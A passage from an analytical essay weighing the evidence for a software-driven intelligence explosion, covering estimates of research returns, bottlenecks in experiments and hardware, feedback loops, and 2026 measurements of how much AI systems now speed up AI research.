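The median estimates above 1 support the singularity hypothesis less than they seem to, because computing power grew throughout the periods studied and human researchers did nearly all the work. Epoch AI concludes that its data are consistent with an explosion driven by software alone but are not strong evidence for one. It considers accelerating growth more likely if computing power increases along with algorithmic efficiency, since progress in hardware and software may depend on each other.

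Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation applies when research effort grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that a large enough increase in their number would produce any amount of progress almost immediately. But researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some ideas depend on earlier ones.

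Progress could still be rapid for a short time if r is close to 1. A defender of the singularity hypothesis who needs only a thousandfold rise in efficiency can therefore accept much of the uncertainty in these estimates, provided the first doubling is fast.

### Shrinking gains on MMLU

Some skeptics infer diminishing returns from benchmark scores. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compares spending on AI research and development with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6. El Louadi concludes that each improvement costs more than the last and that this helps refute the idea of an intelligence explosion.

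The argument fails because no model can score above 100 percent. Suppose a model's capability rises by an equal amount each year, and its score follows the S-shaped curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the score rises from 50 to 73 percent in the first year, it reaches 88, 95 and 98 percent over the next three years. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although progress never slowed. Even if each year's rise in capability were 20 percent larger than the last, the gains would shrink from 23 points to 2.

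A smaller gain in accuracy can eliminate a larger share of a model's errors. A model that improves from 44 to 60.1 percent gains 16.1 points and eliminates 29 percent of its errors, while one that improves from 90 to 93.6 percent gains only 3.6 points but eliminates 36 percent. R&D World describes a similar slowdown on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, where accuracy reached 91.5 percent in late 2024. Gains may have slowed because the test has little room left for improvement.

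The spending figures don't support the conclusion either. They come mostly from PitchBook and CB Insights, firms that track investment, and investors' money pays for much besides research. If one accepts the figures, spending grew at about 0.31 a year. Dividing the growth rate of training efficiency, 1.1, by 0.31 gives an r of about 3.5, far above the threshold. This estimate is unreliable, but it shows that El Louadi's conclusion comes from the choice of test.

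El Louadi also assumes that in an intelligence explosion, each improvement would require less effort than the last. But growth can accelerate even if the effort per improvement rises, as long as the supply of AI research rises faster.

### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing data will add little, and that researchers would now learn more from experiments. They suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much each group improves the software, to test how strongly progress depends on computing power. Halving a group's usual budget would cut its effective research input by 37 percent if ε is 0.67, but by only 13 percent if ε is 0.2. An experiment with enough groups could distinguish between these values, which would narrow the dispute over how to count research effort.

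Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Other experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much of the measured progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider an explosion somewhat less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce and filter data themselves.

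Running these experiments at the scale of the largest models takes as much computing power as training one of those models, which few organizations can afford. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and preferred to study which research tasks AI systems still cannot do and how quickly that is changing.

Randomly assigning computing budgets would also provide almost no information about β, which reflects how fast the supply of ideas runs out. An experiment lasting a few months measures what computing power contributes while that supply stays roughly the same, but r depends just as much on β. To estimate β, researchers would have to repeat the experiment over several generations of algorithms, with the same budgets each time, and record how much the gains shrink.

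## Bottlenecks and physical limits

High returns to research cannot produce an intelligence explosion if one slow part of the process holds up the rest. Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. He takes one version of the argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. An algorithm consists of parts such as search, calculation and storage. If engineers can speed up without limit the parts that take nine tenths of the running time, but cannot speed up the others, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster.

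Suppose a program takes 100 minutes to run, and engineers can speed up only the parts that take 90 of those minutes. Making those parts ten times as fast cuts the total to 19 minutes, and making them a hundred times as fast cuts it to 10.9, but no further improvement to them can bring it below 10.

Thorstad expects AI research to run into bottlenecks. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time, so some of these may already be nearly as good as they can be. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialized equipment and large amounts of energy. He accepts that people may speed up many of these processes, but finds it implausible that all of them will become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

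The arithmetic is correct for a program with a fixed list of steps, but research is more flexible. A team waiting for slow experiments can spend more time on theory and choose its experiments more carefully. The slow part can also shrink. If engineers learn to speed up nine tenths of the remaining slow tenth, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 10 to 100. The strength of the objection depends on how well fast work can replace slow work and how quickly the slow part shrinks.

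### How much the slowest tasks matter

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Suppose AI systems can do a share α of all research tasks and only people can do the rest. Tadepalli shows that if σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labor raises research effort to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks that AI systems can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
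|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

When σ is 0, no task can substitute for another. If AI systems take over nine tenths of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the remaining tenth. Each of those tasks then gets ten times as much human work, so research effort rises tenfold, as in Thorstad's case. When σ is higher, plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work, and the same bottleneck allows a much larger gain. When σ is 1 or more, the gain has no upper limit.

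Nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model of automation across the whole economy, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 90 percent automation, the ceiling over this range runs from 10 to about 760,000. The nine-tenths argument therefore gives the lowest possible ceiling, and a skeptic who relies on it has to show that research tasks are that hard to substitute.

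The ceilings also overstate what AI systems could achieve, because they assume unlimited AI labor. The next table shows how research effort depends on the amount of AI labor in the same model, with σ at 0.61.

| AI labor, as a multiple of the human staff | 90% of tasks automated | 99% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 68 times | 101 times |
| 1,000 | 207 times | 960 times |
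| 10,000 | 315 times | 7,800 times |
| Unlimited | 370 times | 134,000 times |

When 90 percent of tasks are automated, going from 100 to 10,000 times as much AI labor raises research effort less than fivefold, because the tasks humans still do limit it. Economists call this a Baumol effect. When AI labor is ten times the human staff, automating more tasks adds nothing, because the same computing power has to be spread across all of them.

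### Tadepalli's two conditions

An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires AI systems to take over a growing share of research tasks while also becoming more efficient at the tasks they already do. Rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

Progress in efficiency and progress in capability each have their own return, and both returns must exceed 1. The efficiency return, a version of r, is the number of times the AI labor that a fixed stock of chips can supply doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability return is the same measure for the ceiling on research effort, which rises as AI systems take over more tasks.

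Tadepalli estimates the returns from six inputs. The growth rates are continuously compounded yearly rates.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Fall in the human share of tasks for each 1 percent rise in the horizon | 1.31% | 0.52–1.87% |
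| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The two returns are

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

With unrounded inputs, the capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold, and it would still be about 1.35 if σ were 0. However, the figure of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects often last for months, so the estimate depends on the pattern continuing far beyond the measured tasks. If the true figure is at the low end of its range and σ is 0, the capability return falls to about 0.54.

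The efficiency return is much closer to the threshold. Its numerator, 0.92, is a weighted average of four growth rate estimates. The estimate based on the falling cost of running models, 1.17, gets half the weight, and the other three, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, get a sixth each. The 0.09 estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Weighting all four equally would lower the efficiency return to 0.92, while leaving out the lowest would raise it to 1.26. Both choices are defensible, so the central estimate is not enough to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on.

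To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, producing an explosion. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37 percent, only the efficiency return in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

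The 49 percent figure is how often the conditions hold across ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The evidence is noisy and comes from past AI development, so it cannot support a precise probability even if the model is right.

The model also makes two simplifications that may understate the chance of an explosion. AI systems in it never take over all research tasks, and better-than-human judgment about what to study counts as just another gain in efficiency. But the model may overstate the chance by leaving out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Tadepalli considers this one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

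### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers can produce ideas without limit and still make little progress if they cannot test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this would prevent an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Here σ measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing power in research. In the notation of Jones's equation, growth in algorithmic efficiency becomes explosive only under these conditions:

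- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, so r must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)·λ must exceed β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research effort. This is the correction that Ho and Whitfill used to cut their estimates of r by a factor of three.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier.

A negative β would have allowed human researchers to cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so a software intelligence explosion depends largely on whether σ is below 1.

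One study estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should respond by using far more computing power per employee. The main estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This favors defenders of the singularity hypothesis, because it means that companies use about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing.

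The alternative version counts experiments instead of raw computing power, because it assumes that researchers must test their ideas at close to the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

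Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most cases, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Calculating the price of computing differently reduces the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is below the threshold, although they describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar.

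A more basic question is whether researchers need large experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that they make the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If companies use the gain to build a better top model, a full-scale test takes up as much of their computing power as before. If researchers could predict results from runs a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments, but a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. A defender of the singularity hypothesis needs AI systems to keep getting better at these predictions.

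If researchers and experiments are complements, the ceiling on research effort could be very low. Whitfill and Wu's equation for research effort gives this ceiling when AI labor is unlimited but the number of experiments is fixed. If computing power accounts for 67 percent of research costs, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, effort rises only 1.5-fold when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, fivefold when it is 0.8, and 37-fold when it is 0.9. Even the highest of these is a tenth of the 370-fold ceiling in Tadepalli's model, so a shortage of experiments is a more serious objection to a software intelligence explosion than a shortage of people for the last few tasks.

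Algorithms that improve efficiency only at larger scale make the shortage worse. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale multiplied efficiency by 2,700, while all the others together multiplied it by only about 2.6.

### Training time, waiting time and data

Forethought examines training time as a separate bottleneck, because training a new model from scratch takes months. If training takes four months, a company can complete only three generations of models a year, so a thousandfold gain in one year would require a tenfold gain from each generation.

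A company can shorten training time by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. If algorithms become four times as efficient, the next model can use twice as much effective computation and still finish training in half the time. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training or better tools. Forethought concludes that, with such workarounds possible, training time need not prevent a runaway feedback loop. This is plausible for the first few generations of models, but not for an unlimited number, because testing and deploying each version also takes time.

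Experiments that depend on one another create a similar delay. If a discovery takes 100 experiments in sequence and each lasts a week, the work takes almost two years, however many researchers are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this kind of limit as an objection to the usual practice of inferring an explosion from past growth rates alone.

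Data might also run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists slow growth in data, along with limited computing power, among the things that could slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention a counterargument, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would themselves relieve the shortage, though they would help most with existing text and less where the missing data depend on slow events in the world, such as the outcome of a medical treatment.

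### Transistors, heat, power and money

An explosion driven by hardware faces physical limits. Thorstad's example is the expected end of Moore's law. The best circuits have transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. As transistors shrink further, they become harder to make, and quantum effects may interfere with them. Packing more of them into the same area also takes more energy, which is expensive and can overheat the circuit.

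By a rough calculation, shrinking transistors to the width of a single atom would fit about 100 times as many into the same area, which is fewer than seven doublings. Shrinking alone therefore could not provide a thousandfold gain. Engineers can also stack transistors in layers or design chips for a single purpose, although stacking makes it harder to remove heat.

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can point out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on very little power. This is a good reply to the claim that physical laws rule out superintelligence, but it doesn't show that engineers can soon build anything as energy-efficient.

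Money may run short before physical limits matter. Thorstad notes that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, which makes it increasingly hard to sustain progress by spending more. According to figures Tadepalli collects, the computation used to train the leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen only about 1.3-fold. Spending then has to grow about 3.5-fold a year to keep up. At that rate, a company that starts with $1 billion, OpenAI's budget for research computing in 2024, would need $1 trillion in less than six years.

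Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may constrain computing power. They add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. A shortage of money or electricity could therefore slow software research too, even though better software does not itself require new factories.

### Limits that prevent acceleration and limits that end it

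Thorstad concludes from the example of Moore's law that any path to better AI will eventually meet physical limits that are hard to overcome. The weak point of this argument is the timing, because a limit counts against the singularity hypothesis only if it prevents growth from accelerating or ends the acceleration early. Growth could accelerate for a long time before reaching a physical limit.

In the growth equation dI/dt = k·I^p, bottlenecks such as a shortage of experiments can hold p below 1 from the beginning. Tasks that still require people can have the same effect if AI systems take them over too slowly. Limits such as the smallest possible transistor and the most efficient possible algorithm act like the distant ceiling K in the logistic equation.

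As in Ord's argument about generation times, a minimum training time prevents growth from speeding up indefinitely, but growth can still be exponential and fast. Shortages of power, factories and capital slow the supply of new chips but do not directly limit what better algorithms can do on existing ones.

Physical limits are therefore Thorstad's weaker argument against a software intelligence explosion, unless he can show that today's algorithms are already near the best possible. His bottleneck argument is stronger because it can apply from the start, but it depends on how easily research inputs can replace one another, which the available data do not settle.

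### How large a finite burst could be

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. They use a central r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli lists computer vision as the basis for these values, so the estimate shares the weaknesses of the computer vision data.

METR's time horizon would grow about 50-fold in three years if it doubled every 196 days, and about 330-fold if it doubled every 131 days. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach between about five months and two and a half years of full-time human work. AI systems could then complete many whole research projects, but even a 330-fold gain is well short of a thousandfold one.

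A bottleneck can also leave room for a burst. Suppose AI systems raise research effort to M times its old level and a bottleneck then keeps it there. In Jones's equation, growth stays above its starting rate until efficiency, A, has risen by a factor of

M^(λ/β) = M^r

The table applies this formula to the ceilings for 90 percent automation, assuming that λ is 0.5, that efficiency initially triples each year, and that research effort reaches the ceiling immediately. Each cell gives the total gain in efficiency before growth falls back to its starting rate, and compares how long that gain takes with how long it would take at the starting rate.

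| Ceiling on research effort | r = 0.8 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6-fold; 1.0 year instead of 1.7 | 18-fold; 1.6 years instead of 2.6 |
| 100 times | 40-fold; 1.3 years instead of 3.4 | 320-fold; 2.0 years instead of 5.2 |
| 370 times | 110-fold; 1.4 years instead of 4.3 | 1,600-fold; 2.2 years instead of 6.7 |

Even with r at 0.8, more than three years of software progress could be compressed into 16 months if the ceiling on research effort is 100 times its starting level. Bottlenecks could therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration without ruling out a dangerous burst. But a shortage of experiments could shrink the burst to almost nothing. If the shortage limits the rise in research effort to 1.5-fold and r is 1.25, growth returns to its starting rate before efficiency has doubled.

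### Feedback through hardware and the economy

Many of these ceilings exist only because the argument for a software intelligence explosion holds the number of chips fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe software as one of three feedback loops. In the other two, AI systems could help design better chips and produce more of them.

Hardware improvements make the condition for acceleration easier to meet. Suppose research effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by computing power. Each doubling of research effort then adds r doublings through software and more through hardware. Growth accelerates when the two returns add up to more than 1. If the return for software is 0.8, the return for hardware only needs to exceed 0.2. The return for chip density was about 5 under Moore's law, but a better chip design adds nothing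 to research until factories have produced the chips.

AI systems that raise economic output also raise the money available for research, which creates another feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with the technological links between fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI systems take over tasks fast enough, a requirement close to Tadepalli's capability condition.

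This is the defender's best answer to estimates of r below 1, because weak returns in software alone would no longer rule out a singularity. But the simulation assumes that AI systems have already taken over all software research. The economic loop also has to be far stronger than any on record. Spending on AI computing would have to keep growing several-fold a year, while the latest doubling of world output took 19 years.

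Hardware and economic feedback would probably also be slower. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops outside software may take 5 to 20 years, rather than a few months, to transform the world. It describes the case for some acceleration as more robust than most people realize. A simple example gives a similar timescale: if building and equipping new chip factories takes two years, and each round of construction quadruples the world's computing power, a thousandfold increase takes ten years.

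However, at the rate of return that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured, a thousandfold increase in computing power would lengthen AI systems' time horizon only about 22-fold. Further gains would have to come from better algorithms or from running many more copies, and both raise the questions about experiments and substitution again.

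## How much AI systems now speed up AI research

The estimates of r in the earlier sections come from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do part of it, so economists can begin to measure how much a more capable system adds to the research that produces the next one. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of this effect in September 2026. They concluded that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

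### A threshold of 15 percent per ECI point

Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r, the returns to research, at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, so they treat e^ECI as the quantity of capability. In Epoch AI's data, this quantity grows as about the 6.5th power of computation, so each doubling of computation adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

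Nobody has measured how research effort responds to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the response must be to keep progress from slowing. They get 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points of capability, and those points have to double research effort. That works out to about 15 percent per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic, which develops both models, would meet the condition if switching to the newer one made its research 15 percent more productive.

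They then estimate the actual response from the recent past. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with Claude Code, a program that lets the model write and run code. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers clearly more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

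4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent per point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56. A doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only 48 percent, so progress would slow down without more people or chips.

### How firm the negative verdict is

The conclusion changes if algorithms improve faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Their threefold figure covers only pretraining. For AI development as a whole, they also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold growth a year. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the estimated 9 percent meets the condition.

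But the fourfold speed-up was self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The table applies their calculation to several speed-ups. The last two columns give the product of the three elasticities, which has to exceed 1.

| Speed-up over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
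|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8-fold | 14% | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Over those 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort almost twelvefold at the slower rate, but only 3.2-fold at the faster rate. The condition therefore holds only if the highest estimate of algorithmic progress is right and the engineers exaggerated very little.

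The calculation also treats faster work by people as an equal increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the true increase is usually smaller, because labor is only one input to research. If computing power has a weight of 67 percent, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, quadrupling researchers' work multiplies research effort by only about 1.6. That is less than 3 percent per point, and the product is 0.39 even with tenfold efficiency growth. A defender can answer, as Forethought does, that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. But this does not justify using the 9 percent figure, which describes only what people can do with AI assistance.

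A better argument for the defender is that 9 percent is an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 10 of the 16 points brought a 1.5-fold speed-up and the last 6 raised it to fourfold, the recent gain would be about 18 percent per point, above the threshold even with the slower estimate of algorithmic progress. This split is invented, but the available data cannot rule it out.

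Laboratory budgets provide a separate check. A laboratory can get more research done by using a more capable model or by running more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that one ECI point is worth the same as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even at 30 percent, that share would have to be at least half for each point to add 15 percent to total effort. With tenfold efficiency growth, a quarter could be enough.

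No laboratory publishes the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, OpenAI's was at most 1 percent at the start of those six months. The negative conclusion is therefore probably right for most of the period it covers, but it could become outdated quickly.

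### What Anthropic reports about its own work

The most detailed figures on automated research come from Anthropic. According to its *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

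More code does not mean proportionately more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR still thinks the figure is informative. He argues in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. If eight times the code only doubled productivity, the value of code would rise only with the cube root of its quantity.

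The fourfold estimate has a similar weakness. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The poll also covered only people's own output, not how fast Claude was improving.

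In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" a task at AL4, where it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

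IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic's models therefore rated their own importance. The rise since February is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, but outsiders cannot check it.

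The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took people no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If people also did the work at AL3 twice as fast, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. The index is consistent with either figure. Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 agents were at work in the company at any one time in August, but that figure does not show how much each one contributed.

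Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because each person could direct far more work. This does not follow, because the work people must still do limits the speed-up, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Anthropic already faces such a limit, because its engineers produce code faster than people can review it.

### Discoveries in public records

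If AI systems were already speeding up research greatly, the number of discoveries should be rising. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this rise in public records, treating January 2026 as a possible turning point. The results differ sharply between fields.

| Field | Evidence | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Known flaws in OpenSSL: 6 in 2025, 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
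| Software security | Known flaws in Firefox: 210 in 2025, 342 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers: 377 in January, 743 in July | More papers, of uncertain value |
| Mathematics | Problems solved with AI from well-known lists: 3 in 2026 | Some acceleration, but weak evidence |
| Algorithms | Seven long-running records of efficiency | No clear acceleration |

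The last row matters most for an intelligence explosion, because the software feedback loop has to produce better algorithms. One of the seven records is for Stockfish, the chess program that Erdil and colleagues studied. Software improvements have added about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the pace has not changed. Developers have credited a language model in only one update, which made the program 0.6 percent faster.

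Another of the records comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. The training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. AI systems are credited in five contributions, but these account for a fairly small share of the progress.

METR calls the lack of acceleration in algorithms "somewhat of a puzzle", given how many companies have announced improvements that their AI systems found. One possible explanation is that laboratories are keeping better training methods secret, as they have good reason to do. Another is that companies, which have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, may have spent much less on improving public chess programs. These explanations weaken the evidence against a feedback loop inside the laboratories, but they don't show that one exists.

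The security records also show how a count of discoveries can exaggerate their importance. The number of newly published flaws rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10 percent. Delay may explain part of this difference, because attackers often start using a flaw months after it becomes public. But in the records that rate severity, counts of more serious flaws also generally accelerated less, though they still accelerated.

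### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why AI agents can make real discoveries without speeding up research for long. They compare improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. Agents pick apples faster and more cheaply than people do, but they can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach every apple.

Let λ be the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. Then

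share of apples left = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the lower branches, where both people and agents pick, and the second covers the upper branches, where only people do. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and agents can reach 40 of them. With a month's budget, people find 10 percent of all the remaining apples, while agents find half of the remaining apples they can reach.

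| Months of equal spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 35 |
| 5 | 41 | 39 |
| 12 | 72 | 40 |

The agents start twice as fast, fall behind in the fifth month and never pick more than 40 apples. However long they run, their contribution equals just under five months of human work. Afterwards, people still pick 10 percent of the remaining apples each month, so the agents have given progress a one-time boost without raising its later percentage rate. The next generation of agents can reach higher apples and gives another one-time boost.

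According to Cunningham and Shetty, agents in March 2026 could improve leading algorithms by roughly as much as a professional could in a week, or perhaps a month. Running the agents twice did not double the gain. Results from the nanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this. Human contestants invented Muon, a training method that cut training time by 21 percent and that developers have since used for several large language models. The agents' contributions included replacing slow code with faster library functions, which saved about 1.2 percent.

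This model still allows an intelligence explosion. Growth sustains itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody knows. The model also doesn't include the help that agents give to human researchers, or human discoveries that could bring new improvements within the agents' abilities. Both omissions make it too pessimistic about AI's contribution. The model is most useful for showing why a burst of early gains shouldn't be taken as evidence of a permanently higher rate of progress.

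### From checkable tasks to broad progress

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this task. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the original code can be improved, and that it does not translate into faster training of real models. In the apple-picking model, the test starts with a full tree. People had already picked most of the low apples in the nanoGPT speedrun, and agents found improvements of around 1 percent.

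Even a large improvement to one part of the training process may barely affect the whole. METR gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, which made an important piece of the code for training Gemini models 23 percent faster but cut total training time by only 1 percent. These figures imply that this code took up about 5 percent of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that.

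A computer can also check the results of such tasks within minutes, which is not true of much research. Anthropic describes a broader project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weaker model's own performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

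Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. This is progress, but the test favors the models because it includes only human mistakes. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. If research consisted of equal numbers of both kinds of moment, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher about 42 percent of the time.

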